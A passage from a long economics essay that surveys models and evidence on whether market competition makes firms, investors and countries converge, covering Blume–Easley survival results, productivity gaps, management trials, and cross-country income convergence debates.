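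The model counts firms rather than their owners' wealth, which is a more important problem for the question about principals. The firm that fails after 121 years has by then paid its owners about 130 million on average, and the other firm would need 260 years to pay as much. If the dynasty spreads its dividends across many unrelated firms, it can outlast all of them. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive eventually outnumber profit maximizers, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. Dutta and Radner's theorem refutes Friedman's claim about which firms will be left, but it doesn't show that owners who maximize profits lose their share of the world's resources.

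### When prices change with the mix of firms

Tjalling Koopmans raised a more basic objection in 1957. If economists believe in profit maximization because selection works against firms that do anything else, he wrote, "then we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization" it sometimes produces. On this view, economists should model the selection process and work out what behavior it produces.

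*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) did this for a whole economy in which prices depend on what firms produce. Each firm has one owner, who divides its revenue every period between his own consumption and next period's inputs. Nobody can borrow, or invest in anyone else's firm.

In this model, survival depends on the owner's patience as well as on the firm's rate of return. Suppose the charity reinvests 95% of its revenue in a firm that turns each dollar of inputs into $1.08, and the dynasty reinvests 90% in a firm that turns each dollar into $1.10. The charity's capital grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026 each period, while the dynasty's shrinks by a factor of 0.90 × 1.10 = 0.99. The less efficient firm drives out the more efficient one because its owner wants to spend less now.

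If all owners are equally patient, the result is closer to what Friedman expected, and a firm whose return is consistently below that of a profit maximizer disappears. But if each of two firms is the only maker of some good, neither can disappear, because the price of its good would rise without limit as the good became scarce. Blume and Easley also show that if the economy settles down with every technology in use, it reaches the same outcome as an ideal competitive market.

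But it need not settle down. In their first example, one firm mostly makes good X and another mostly makes good Y, and consumers want the two together, like tea and milk. If the first firm has a little too much money, it makes too much X. The price of X falls, and the firm takes a loss and can afford too few inputs in the next period. X is then scarce and expensive, so the firm makes a large profit and overproduces again. These swings continue if a 1% glut of X relative to Y lowers the relative price of X by more than about 2.5%, and die out if it lowers the price by less.

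In one case that Blume and Easley plot, a 1% glut of one good lowers its relative price by about 4%. In the balanced outcome, the first firm accounts for 53% of input spending. If its share starts at 60%, their equations put it at 40% in the next period, then 81%, 33%, 91% and 51%. Both firms maximize profits throughout, but the economy never reaches the efficient mix of goods.

Their second example has four firms, each of which turns one unit of input into some of each good:

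| Firm | Good X | Good Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Firms 3 and 4 are wasteful. If firms 1 and 2 split a unit of input 90 to 10, they make 0.905 of X and 0.19 of Y, more of both goods than firm 3 makes from a unit. If they split it 30 to 70, they make more of both than firm 4. Yet if consumers want the two goods together strongly enough, only firms 3 and 4 survive.

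The likely reason is that specialized firms suffer most when prices swing. A firm that gains 50% in one period and loses 40% in the next has 10% less than it started with, even though its average return is positive. A firm that makes some of both goods has steadier returns and can outgrow a specialized one. Blume and Easley note that if firms 1 and 2 merged, the new firm could divide its inputs sensibly and would drive the others out.

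In another simulation, only the two wasteful firms exist at first, and then an entrepreneur discovers firm 1's technology. She loses her money even if she starts with a third of all the capital. An efficient method can therefore fail because nobody yet uses the method that would complement it.

These are constructed examples, and firms 1 and 2 disappear only when consumers are extremely reluctant to substitute one good for the other. The model also has no market for capital. When Blume and Easley let owners invest in any firm and assume that everyone foresees prices correctly, wasteful firms get no money from the start, so there are none for selection to eliminate. Mistaken investors may keep a wasteful firm going, and its survival then depends on whether competition eliminates those investors.

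### Only what somebody has tried

Alchian's claim holds up best of the three original ones. He wrote that how common a method becomes depends on both the chance that somebody tries it and the chance that it succeeds once tried. Competition can remove the bakery that bakes for 95 cents, and if it is fierce enough, the one that bakes for 90, but it does not make anyone think of a way to bake for 70.

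This can keep an industry from using its best method for a long time. Suppose ten new bakeries open each year, and each has one chance in a thousand of using the 70-cent method. The first to use it will appear after about 100 years on average. If only one in five such bakeries survives its early losses, the average wait for one that lasts is about 500 years. Until then, every bakery in town may be an 80-cent one, and an economist who assumed they were all maximizing profits would have no reason to doubt it.

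## Do investors with different preferences end up investing alike?

In Blume and Easley's model of firms, a patient owner with a poor method drove out an impatient owner with a better one. Each owner had money in only one firm, but investors can usually spread their money over many assets. They also differ in how much risk they accept and in what they expect to happen. Economists have asked whether competition in asset markets removes these differences too.

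Most of their models use a simple security that pays a dollar if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise. Markets are complete if investors can buy such a security for every event that matters to them, so that they can bet on or insure against any of those events. A strategy consists of a savings rule, which sets the share of wealth an investor keeps invested, and a portfolio rule, which divides that money among the securities.

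### When everyone follows a fixed rule

Suppose each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, and one security pays only in wet years and another only in dry years. The dynasty always puts half its investments in each, while the charity always puts 70% in the wet-year security. Both keep the same share of their wealth invested. In a wet year the charity gains on the dynasty by a factor of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. In a dry year the dynasty gains on the charity by a factor of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. After one wet year and one dry year, the dynasty has gained about 19% on the charity. If they start with equal wealth, the dynasty holds about 99% of their combined wealth after 25 wet and 25 dry years.

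Blume and Easley describe the general result, which they proved in a 1992 paper. If one investor's rule gives that investor's share of total wealth a higher expected growth rate than any other rule, the investor eventually holds all the wealth, and prices become what they would be if nobody else were in the market. The winning rule is to save at least as large a share as anyone else and to divide the savings according to the true probabilities, as the dynasty does. Gamblers call dividing money this way the Kelly rule.

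A rational investor can lose to one who follows this rule. For example, an investor who cares only about the average return will put everything on whichever security looks cheapest for its odds of paying out, and will lose it all the first time that security doesn't pay.

Farmland and company shares pay something in most years. Amir, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé extended the result to such assets in 2005, for investors who all save the same share of their wealth and whose portfolio rules ignore current prices. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and a farm pays 3 in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, while a port always pays 1. The farm provides 75% of all payoffs in wet years and 50% in dry ones, or 62.5% on average, so the winning rule is to keep 62.5% of the money in the farm. This rule drives out every other unless another investor ends up holding the same fraction of every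 asset. That investor earns the market's return, and so keeps his share of total wealth without knowing any probabilities.

Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé then showed in 2006 that the rule is evolutionarily stable, meaning roughly that once nearly everyone uses it, a newcomer with a little money and a different rule cannot increase its share of total wealth. Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2004), in *Survival of the Fittest on Wall Street*, had already simulated such a contest using the actual dividends of companies in the Dow Jones index. Their rule ended with all the wealth against fixed portfolios taken from standard finance theory, and some seemingly rational strategies did very badly. Because the competitors were simulated, we can't tell from this contest how such a rule would do against investors who adapt.

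In all these models, strategies converge by takeover, so the winner's values spread along with its rule.

### When investors choose how much to save

Investors with their own goals rarely save a fixed share regardless of what they expect to earn. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let investors choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately end up with the wealth. This seems to conflict with the 1992 paper, which showed that an investor with wrong beliefs can end up with the wealth if nobody follows the winning rule.

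Both results can be right, because saving can make up for a badly chosen portfolio. Economists measure caution with a number called relative risk aversion. An investor with a score of 1 values each doubling of spending equally, and one with a lower score is more willing to take risks. Suppose each year has a 60% chance of being wet, and a correct bet always returns two dollars for each dollar bet. The dynasty and the charity are equally patient and both have a risk aversion of 0.5, but the dynasty knows the true odds and the charity believes the chance is 55%.

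By the formulas in Blume and Easley (2008), *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, the dynasty puts 69% on wet because of its appetite for risk. The charity puts 60% on wet, which is the Kelly bet, because its mistake offsets its appetite for risk. If both must save the same share of their wealth, the charity grows about 1.9% a year faster. If each chooses its own savings, the dynasty saves more because it expects better returns (97.9% of its wealth against 95.0%, if both have a discount factor of 0.97), and it grows about 1% a year faster.

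In a simulation by LeBaron (2007) that selected investors only by wealth, wealth flowed to those with the best forecasts when all investors had a risk aversion of 1. With other levels of risk aversion, it flowed to investors whose forecasts were far from the best.

### The survival index

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) generalized Sandroni's result. In complete markets where total resources stay within fixed limits, who survives depends only on how much each investor discounts the future and how accurate his beliefs are.

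The discount factor measures patience. An investor with a discount factor of 0.99 counts satisfaction next year as 99% as important as satisfaction this year. Each investor trades until another dollar is worth its price to him in every year and every event. For any two investors, this gives:

(value of another dollar to B) / (value of another dollar to A) = K × (a/b)^t × (P_A/P_B)

Here a and b are the two discount factors, t is the number of years elapsed, and K is a constant. P_A and P_B are the probabilities that A and B originally gave to the sequence of events that occurred. If the right-hand side grows without limit, B's spending must shrink towards zero, because A can't spend more than the total available.

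B's risk aversion affects only how fast his spending falls towards zero. By the time an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to him as it was at the start, his spending has fallen to about 1/10,000 of its original level if his risk aversion is 1, and to about a tenth if it is 4.

The survival index turns this into a single number for each investor:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy

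Relative entropy measures how wrong the investor's beliefs are. For each possible event, take the true probability times ln(true probability / believed probability), and add up the results. The total is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. If wet and dry years are equally likely, three investors might score as follows:

| Discount factor | Believed chance of a wet year | ln(discount factor) | Relative entropy | Survival index |
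|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.55 | −0.0101 | 0.0050 | −0.0151 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | −0.0202 | 0 | −0.0202 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | −0.0101 | 0.0204 | −0.0305 |

Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. Here the patient investor with the small error beats the accurate but less patient one, who beats the patient investor with the larger error. With these discount factors, a patient investor can put the chance of a wet year as high as about 57% and still win. In the long run, the price of a bet on a wet year reflects the winner's belief that the chance is 55%, so the price is permanently wrong.

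Selection at these rates is slow. If the first two investors start equal and both have a risk aversion of 1, the first takes about 900 years on average to reach 99% of total spending. If both have a risk aversion of 4, it takes about 3,600 years. Blume and Easley leave copying out of their models, partly because they expect learning in developed financial markets to be much slower than trading. That may be true over a trading season, but in 900 years the less successful investor would have plenty of time to notice and copy its rival's portfolio.

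Investors can also learn from what happens, but some learn more slowly than others. Among equally patient investors who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and could all discover the truth, those who have to estimate more unknown quantities learn more slowly, and their share of wealth eventually shrinks toward zero. The winner's lead, measured as a ratio, grows only about as fast as a power of time. With one extra quantity to estimate, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of years, so it takes 100 times as long to become ten times as large.

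If two investors tie for the highest index, their shares of wealth need not settle down. Suppose one believes the chance of a wet year is 40% and the other believes it is 60%, when the truth is 50%. A long run of wet years moves nearly all the wealth to the second investor, and a long enough run of dry years moves it back to the first. Blume and Easley show that each investor will come arbitrarily close to holding all the wealth infinitely often. Their strategies never converge, and prices keep swinging between the levels their two beliefs imply.

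### Patience is selected, but purpose is not

The index does not depend on what investors spend their money on. If the dynasty, the charity and the state are equally patient and forecast equally accurately, none of them ever comes to hold nearly all the wealth.

Investors with different preferences don't necessarily invest alike. Suppose two investors have a total income of 110 in good years and 90 in bad ones, and share it equally in an average year. If the first has a risk aversion of 1 and the second has a risk aversion of 2, the first takes about 56.7 in good years and 43.4 in bad ones, while the second takes 53.3 and 46.6. Competition selects against errors and impatience but not against caution, so both investors survive and their strategies can differ forever.

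A charity with bad forecasts can converge with the dynasty by hiring its forecasters. Patience is harder to adopt because it is part of what an investor wants, unless the charity can postpone its goals without abandoning them.

Long before the survival index, Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if some people discounted the future more heavily than others, society would divide into the thrifty, who would have all they wanted, and the improvident, who would live at subsistence level. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for households that can't borrow against future wages. The return on capital settles at the rate where the most patient household neither adds to its savings nor spends them down, which is about 1.01% a year for a discount factor of 0.99. A household with a discount factor of 0.98 would need about 2.04% to do the same, so it runs down its savings and ends up living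 on its wages.

Becker's less patient households keep their wages only because they can't sell them in advance. In Blume and Easley's complete markets, such households can sell all their future income, and their spending falls towards zero. Governments that can't sign away their successors' taxes are probably closer to Becker's case.

An investor who vanishes may still have succeeded by their own standards. An impatient principal gives up later spending to spend more now, and a charity that spends everything in a decade may have done what it set out to do. However, *Despite Absolute Information Advantages, All Investors Incur Welfare Loss* (2024), which studies investors with unequal information, reports a link between survival and higher utility.

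### Growth favours values that are hard to satisfy

The survival index assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits. If the economy keeps growing, Blume and Easley show that another term enters:

new index = survival index + (1 − risk aversion) × growth rate of total resources

Suppose total resources grow by 2% a year and everyone has accurate beliefs. A patient investor with a discount factor of 0.99 and a risk aversion of 2 now scores −0.0101 − 0.02 = −0.0301. A less patient investor with a discount factor of 0.98 and a risk aversion of 1 still scores −0.0202, and so eventually holds almost all the wealth.

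Risk has little to do with this, since the same thing happens if growth is perfectly certain. In this formula, risk aversion also measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. An investor with high risk aversion expects another dollar to mean little to him later, when he is richer, so he spends more now. Competition in a growing economy therefore favours principals for whom extra spending loses its value slowly. A charity that wants a fixed number of bed nets is at a disadvantage against one that values the thousandth life saved as much as the first, even if both care equally about the future.

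Some purposes are easier to satisfy than others, which qualifies the claim that purposes don't matter. This effect disappears if everyone's spending loses value at the same rate. It also doesn't lead to coexistence in the simplest cases, because one investor still has the highest score. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds a single survivor even when investors learn, hold very different beliefs and judge their spending by a standard that shifts over time.

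### When investors can't make the bets they want

Complete markets are an idealization. For example, nobody can buy a security that pays out if a particular government falls in 2140. When some bets are unavailable, an investor with wrong beliefs can defeat an accurate one, and Blume and Easley give an example of this.

Two equally patient investors with a risk aversion of 0.5 buy the same asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, and the other believes it will triple. The accurate investor saves a quarter of his wealth each period, and the optimist saves three-eighths because he expects more from saving. Since both earn the same return, the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate investor's grows by half each period. If they start equal, the accurate investor holds about 16% of their combined wealth after four periods and 2.5% after nine.

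The accurate investor can't profit from being right, because no asset lets him bet against his rival's forecast. Blume and Easley concede that the example is contrived, but the mechanism seems general. A state that overestimates the value of conquest or a family that overestimates the value of its land might likewise outgrow more realistic rivals by saving more. The optimist would have no such advantage if both investors had a risk aversion of 1, because such investors save the same share whatever return they expect. Blume and Easley report Sandroni's observation that even incomplete markets favour accurate investors of this kind.

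Other examples point the same way. Beker and Chattopadhyay found a case in which an accurate and patient investor disappears from a market with only money and one risky asset. In their model some investor usually disappears, but beliefs don't determine which one. Sciubba found that if investors have to pay for information, those who remain uninformed can survive.

Selection also requires competition. Leoni (2008), in *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, models a monopolist that forecasts badly. Its errors lower its profits, but the profits stay positive indefinitely unless the errors are extreme. Once a rival with accurate forecasts enters, the monopolist's profits fall to zero.

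### Can a varied group outlast a uniform one?

Even if every careless investor is likely to fail, the group might survive because a few members get lucky. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued this in 1991 about noise traders, who trade on worthless information. They claimed that noise traders earn higher average returns by taking too much risk, and that the winners' gains would raise the group's share of wealth even though most members lost.

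Blume and Easley reply that this works only if there are infinitely many traders. In any finite group, each noise trader's share eventually goes to zero, so the group's share does too. They are right, but this may take a long time to matter. Suppose a thousand traders each make a separate bet every year that is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40%. A typical trader's wealth shrinks despite the positive average return, like that of the specialized firms in Blume and Easley's example. But the group's total wealth would typically keep growing for a century or more before starting to shrink.

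*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) makes a related argument. In its model, rational investors all choose the portfolio that gives each of them the best chance of survival, and sooner or later a single crash closes all their funds at once. Irrational investors each have a worse chance, but they hold different assets, so some of them survive every crash. This result also depends on an unlimited supply of investors, since any fixed number would eventually all fail. Still, it suggests that competitors who converge on the same good strategy also share its weaknesses.

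Selection can also discard useful information. Suppose two equally patient investors believe the chance of a wet year is 40% and 58%, when the truth is 50%. The average of their beliefs is 49%, close to the truth, but the second investor eventually sets the price alone, at 58%, because their error is smaller. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that standard models of selection lose the benefit of averaging opposite errors in this way, and identifies conditions under which it can survive if some investors let the market's consensus influence their beliefs.

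### When caution and patience with spending come apart

The standard formula uses one number for both how much an investor dislikes gambles and how much he dislikes changes in his spending over the years. A state might avoid gambles and still be willing to spend little now and much more in fifty years. Recursive preferences, which economists widely use to explain asset prices, have a separate number for each attitude.

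Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, showed that separating them undoes the result that the most accurate investor wins. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture, works through an example. One investor knows the economy's true average growth rate. The other overestimates it by half a percentage point a year and never learns, while actual growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of two points. Both have the same preferences and are fairly willing to shift spending over time. What happens in the long run depends on how cautious they are:

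| Risk aversion of both investors | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.4 | One of them takes over, and chance decides which |
| About 0.4 to 1.5 | The accurate investor takes over |
| About 1.5 to 10.7 | Both survive |
| Above about 10.7 | The optimist takes over |

Surprisingly, both investors can survive. In the 2013 version of the paper, Borovička explains this by considering an investor who has lost almost all his wealth. Prices then reflect the other investor's opinions, so many assets look like bargains to the small investor. He therefore expects high returns and, if he is willing to shift spending over time, saves a great deal, which can make up for a poor portfolio. If he becomes the larger investor, prices move to match his opinions and the other investor sees the bargains. This is frequency dependence, as with hawks and doves, and it allows investors with different strategies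 to coexist permanently.

If investors have very little caution, one who has fallen behind takes such large risks that he probably falls further behind, so early luck decides the winner, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. Very cautious investors demand a large reward for holding risky assets, and the optimist collects more of it because he holds more of them.

QuantEcon shows that both investors can survive only if risk aversion is greater than the inverse of the willingness to shift spending over time. When the two are equal, preferences reduce to the standard kind and the accurate investor wins again. Borovička argues that both survive at parameter values already common in much of the research on asset prices. Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, adds limits on borrowing and finds in numerical simulations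 that investors with less than fully rational expectations also survive.

The investors in these models differ in their beliefs, and Borovička's two investors have the same preferences. The models therefore don't prove that principals with different values will coexist, but they do remove one reason to expect all surviving principals to hold the same beliefs. The assumption that an investor never revises his opinion is also hard to accept over centuries.

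Even in the standard case, where the accurate investor is certain to win eventually, that can take a very long time. QuantEcon simulates an accurate investor and one who overestimates growth by a tenth of its yearly standard deviation, both starting with equal weight in the economy. The overoptimistic investor still has a 24% chance of being ahead after 200 years, and about a 6% chance after 1,000 years.

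## Have real firms, national economies and states become alike?

In the models, an accurate investor may need centuries to overtake a mistaken one. Real competitors have had less time. Economists have detailed records of factories for about fifty years and estimates of national income for about 150, while historians can follow rival states for longer. These records are long enough to show whether competitors have become more alike so far, and whether this happened by takeover or by adoption.

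### Firms that make the same thing

Firms that make the same product often differ widely in efficiency. If competition worked quickly, the least efficient would have closed or copied the best. *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson 2012) compares plants by total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given combination of inputs such as labour and machinery. In narrow US manufacturing industries, such as the making of saw blades, a plant at the 90th percentile typically produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. In a longer review, Syverson puts the average ratio at 1.92 and says that nearly every study has found large and lasting gaps. Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 in eight Danish industries, some of them services.

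These gaps are far too large to fit the simplest model of market selection. If two plants spent all their revenue on the next year's production, as the three bakeries did, and the weaker one just broke even, the stronger would nearly double its money every year. After eight years, it would hold more than 99% of their combined capital.

Measurement error explains part of these gaps. Statisticians often measure output by revenue, so a plant that charges high prices because it has no local rival looks productive. A plant with unusually skilled workers also looks productive. But competition is also weaker than the model assumes. Syverson tested this in *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004) with ready-mixed concrete, which sets too quickly to travel far, so each area has its own small market. Where construction was dense and customers could easily switch suppliers, plants were more productive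 on average and differed less in productivity, mainly because the least productive plants were missing. Selection seems to remove bad producers when they have close rivals, but many producers don't have any.

### A trial in Indian weaving mills

A gap in productivity doesn't show that the weaker firm could have copied the stronger one. Testing that requires giving ordinary firms the better practices and measuring the results. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) did this in *Does Management Matter?*, a trial involving 28 plants in 17 large Indian firms that wove cotton cloth and had 270 employees on average. A leading consulting company diagnosed the problems of every plant in the experiment, then helped a randomly chosen group fix them. The control plants got only the diagnosis.

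The practices were mostly simple, such as recording defects, tracking inventory, writing down procedures and holding short daily meetings. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, a database of trials, plants that got the extra help cut defects by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, and produced 9.4% more. Productivity rose by about 17% in the first year and annual profit by about $325,000. At market rates the consulting would have cost about $250,000, which the added profit would have covered within a year. Within three years the treated firms had also opened more plants.

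The owners had not done this already, apparently because they doubted that well-known practices, such as measuring defects, would raise their profits, and had often never heard of the less common ones. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* calls this evidence speculative. Bloom and colleagues add that competition had not driven out the badly managed firms, apparently because the better firms had too little managerial time to expand.

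The team returned nine years later. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan, McKenzie and Roberts report that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time. The control plants had dropped many of theirs too. The treated plants still used more of the practices, by 19.7 percentage points according to McKenzie's post on a World Bank blog, and still performed better.

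Many of the practices spread from a firm's experimental plants to its other plants, but few spread from one firm to another. An owner who has seen a practice work can order his other managers to use it, whereas a rival has to notice it, believe in it and find the time to adopt it. Seventeen firms in one industry are a small sample, and firms in better-connected industries may copy each other faster. Still, adoption should have been easy here, since the practices were cheap, profitable and in use elsewhere, yet after nine years they had hardly begun to spread between firms. A charity that hopes to keep its share of the world's resources by copying the dynasty can't assume that the copying will happen by itself.

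### Practices that spread without being better

Some practices spread widely although nobody has shown that they help. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that once an industry or profession has taken shape, its members become more similar without necessarily becoming more efficient. Governments, parent companies and large customers can require a practice. Managers who don't know what works copy organizations that look successful. People with the same degrees and professional associations bring the same ideas to every job.

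In one of their examples, a public television station reorganized into separate divisions on the model of large companies. Its executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and some services were now duplicated, but they expected the change to impress the businesses the station dealt with.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* consists of hypotheses and illustrations, but Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tested a similar idea in the same year. They studied how American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Where state law did not require the reform, a city's characteristics, such as its number of immigrants, at first helped predict whether it would adopt the rules. Later these characteristics predicted very little, which suggests that the late adopters were following a norm. This evidence is not conclusive, because the same pattern would have appeared if cities had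 waited to see whether the reform worked elsewhere.

If DiMaggio and Powell are even partly right, competitors can converge by adopting the same respectable but poor strategy. A hundred charities might hold the same mix of shares and bonds only because their trustees hired the same advisers.

### Company law and the purpose of a company

Lawyers have similarly debated whether the world's companies are coming to follow the same rules. In *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman claimed that the main question was settled in favor of running companies for the benefit of their shareholders, and that rival models, which gave managers, workers or the state more say, had lost. Their reasons were that the alternatives had performed poorly, companies now competed internationally for customers and capital, and ordinary savers who owned shares had become a political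 force. They expected opinion to converge first and the law to follow more slowly.

Lucian Bebchuk and Mark Roe had argued the opposite in *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance* (1999). Large American companies often have thousands of small shareholders, while in much of Europe a family or a bank controls the company. Bebchuk and Roe thought such differences could last because the people who benefit from an arrangement can block its replacement.

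Suppose a family owns half the shares of a company worth 100, and takes 10 of that value for itself through well-paid jobs for relatives and contracts with its other businesses. The shares are then worth 90, so the family has 45 + 10 = 55 and the other shareholders have 45. If the family gave up control, better management would raise the company's value to 105, but the family could no longer take a private share. Its half would be worth only 52.5, so it keeps control, although the company would gain 5 from the change. The other shareholders would gain 7.5 and could afford to compensate the family, but there are thousands of them and each would rather let the others pay. Such families can also use their money and connections to defend the laws that protect them.

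Both sides can point to later events. Rules on independent directors and audit committees have spread to most countries with large stock markets. Yet German companies with more than 2,000 employees must still give half their supervisory board seats to employee representatives. And in 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies, withdrew its earlier statement that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders.

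Hansmann and Kraakman's claim is unusual because it concerns goals as well as practices. But these are the goals of companies, which act as agents for their shareholders. Even if every company in the world adopted the same purpose, shareholders could still disagree about how to spend their dividends.

Firms have therefore become alike mostly by adopting the same practices, often under pressure from laws, professions or advisers, and this can take decades. Their performance has converged much less, and gaps of two to one persist within a single industry. Takeover is easiest to see where competing firms are close together, as in the concrete industry.

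### What it means for countries to converge

In standard growth theory, poor countries have two advantages. Another machine adds more output where machines are scarce, and copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it. Economists therefore look for absolute convergence, in which poorer countries grow faster than richer ones regardless of their other differences. Conditional convergence is the weaker idea that poorer countries grow faster only when compared with countries that are similar in factors such as savings, schooling and institutions. Each country then approaches its own long-run level of income, and countries with different institutions may have permanently different incomes.

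The speed of convergence is the share of the gap in log income that closes each year. At 2% a year, a country with a quarter of the richest countries' income grows about 2.8 percentage points faster than they do and reaches half their income in about 35 years. At 0.7%, it grows about one point faster and takes about a century to reach half.

Baumol (1986), in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, used the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for 1870 to 1979 and found that the productivity of the industrialized market economies had converged remarkably. The planned economies seemed to share in this convergence, but the less developed countries did not.

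Two years later J. Bradford De Long showed that the choice of countries had made the main result almost inevitable. Maddison had collected long records for 16 countries that were rich by the time he wrote, so a country that was poor in 1870 could be in the sample only if it had since grown fast. Japan met that condition, while Argentina, which had looked more promising in 1870, did not. De Long instead used countries that had seemed likely to succeed in 1870, adding Argentina, Chile, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and others and dropping Japan. He also corrected for errors in the early figures, since a country whose 1870 income is underestimated will seem to have caught up even if it hasn't. After these changes, the convergence disappeared.

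Baumol accepted the criticism, but he and Edward Wolff still found convergence among a small group of the initially richest countries, and strong convergence in Europe after 1950. The mistake resembles counting the lineages that evolved sabre teeth without checking how many others faced the same conditions.

National incomes diverged over the long run. Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, estimates that the richest country had about nine times the income per person of the poorest in 1870 and 45 times in 1990. The richest therefore grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster for 120 years. Few poor countries have income statistics for 1870, so Pritchett used the lowest income people could survive on as a minimum for that year. If that minimum is 250, a country with an income per person of 500 today can at most have doubled its income since 1870, which is growth of under 0.6% a year.

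### Did poor countries start to catch up?

Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, found that the pattern had changed since then. For each year from 1960, they compared countries' incomes per person with their growth over the next ten years, leaving out very small countries and those that lived almost entirely off natural resources. Incomes diverged by 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995, but converged by 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. The richest quarter of countries had grown fastest in the 1980s and grew slowest after 2000, while growth in the other three quarters had sped up. At 0.7% a year, catching up would still take centuries.

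Kremer and colleagues also asked whether countries had become more alike in what they do. Of 20 measures comparable over time, including education, investment, taxation and political institutions, 17 had converged significantly between 1985 and 2015, and most had moved towards the levels typical of richer countries. Only lending to the private sector had diverged. Some of these changes, such as the adoption of value-added tax, look like the spread of a technology. Others came with pressure from international organizations, which made loans conditional on lower tariffs, lower inflation and the sale of state firms. DiMaggio and Powell described both routes.

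Their evidence also covers values, which is rare in this literature. In the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions, eight of ten measures had converged since 1990, including views on inequality, tradition, work and the importance of family. This may be the best evidence that competitors who adopt similar practices also come to want similar things, but it is weak evidence that competition is the cause. Rising incomes, television, migration and schooling could also have caused the convergence, and what citizens tell an interviewer may differ from what their state pursues.

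Kremer and colleagues' interpretation of the policies is less certain. In 1985, a country that scored one standard deviation higher on political rights tended to grow about 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the following decade. By 2005 this advantage had disappeared. Perhaps only terrible institutions hold a country back, and fewer countries have them now. Or perhaps the earlier studies tested so many explanations on so few countries that some fit by chance. If so, countries may have copied policies that never had much to do with growth.

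### The reply, and the newest estimates

Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina argued in their published reply, *Comment* (2022), that the trend was a statistical artefact. If a rich country has a long-run income of 40,000 and a poor one has 4,000, each can return quickly to its own level after a boom or recession while both grow at the same average rate over ten years. A comparison that ignores the difference in their long-run levels will then find no convergence. Acemoglu and Molina therefore estimated a separate level for each country. More than 88% of countries then showed convergence, at speeds that had stayed roughly constant for decades. The apparent change came entirely from the part of the simple estimate that depends on the differences between countries' own levels.

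Kremer and colleagues accept the finding but say it answers a different question. They wanted to study how differences between countries change over time, and a method that gives each country its own permanent level removes those differences. When they let the levels change from decade to decade, they found that the levels had moved closer together since 1990.

Kremer and colleagues seem to ask the more relevant question for competitors, because two principals who each return quickly to their own separate paths have not become alike. But Acemoglu and Molina are right that a change in the simple estimate doesn't show that a new force is pulling poor countries up, and that the change could reverse just as easily.

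Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, estimate the speed of convergence in several ways using the same data on 157 countries from 1950 to 2019. The estimates differ mainly because the methods rest on different assumptions about what countries converge to.

| What countries are assumed to approach | Estimated speed | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| One income level for all | 0.3% to 0.6% a year | 171 to 315 years |
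| Separate levels that grow at the same rate | About 3% a year | About 25 years |
| Each country's own path, with its own growth rate | About 11% a year | About 6 years |

Pesaran and Smith find little evidence of convergence between countries. Each country converges quickly to its own path, but this takes about as long as a business cycle, so it probably reflects recovery from recessions. The paths differ partly for reasons that change slowly, such as how safe property is from seizure and how ethnically and linguistically divided a country is. They also find that the benefit of democracy, which Acemoglu and Molina consider well established, is no longer statistically significant once countries can have different trends.

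Recent data weaken the case for convergence. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) forecasts that by 2028 developing economies other than China and India will have gone nearly a decade without narrowing the gap with advanced economies. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly half of developing economies have individually failed to narrow it since 2019, and according to a World Bank report from January, about a quarter were poorer per person at the end of 2025 than in 2019. The group figure pools the countries' output and populations, so large economies dominate it, whereas Kremer and colleagues weight every country equally. Both methods are valid, but they can give different answers about the same decade.

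*Growth, Interrupted* (Imam and Temple, 2025) attributes part of the faster convergence of the early 2000s to fewer and shorter crises. The stall fits this explanation, because the shocks since 2020 have probably slowed convergence. A decade with few debt crises and wars may have looked like a turning point.

National averages also hide differences between groups within a country. Pande and Enevoldsen (2021), in *Growing Pains?*, point out that inequality within countries rose while average incomes across countries converged. The richest families in a poor country may have caught up with those in rich countries while its farmers did not.

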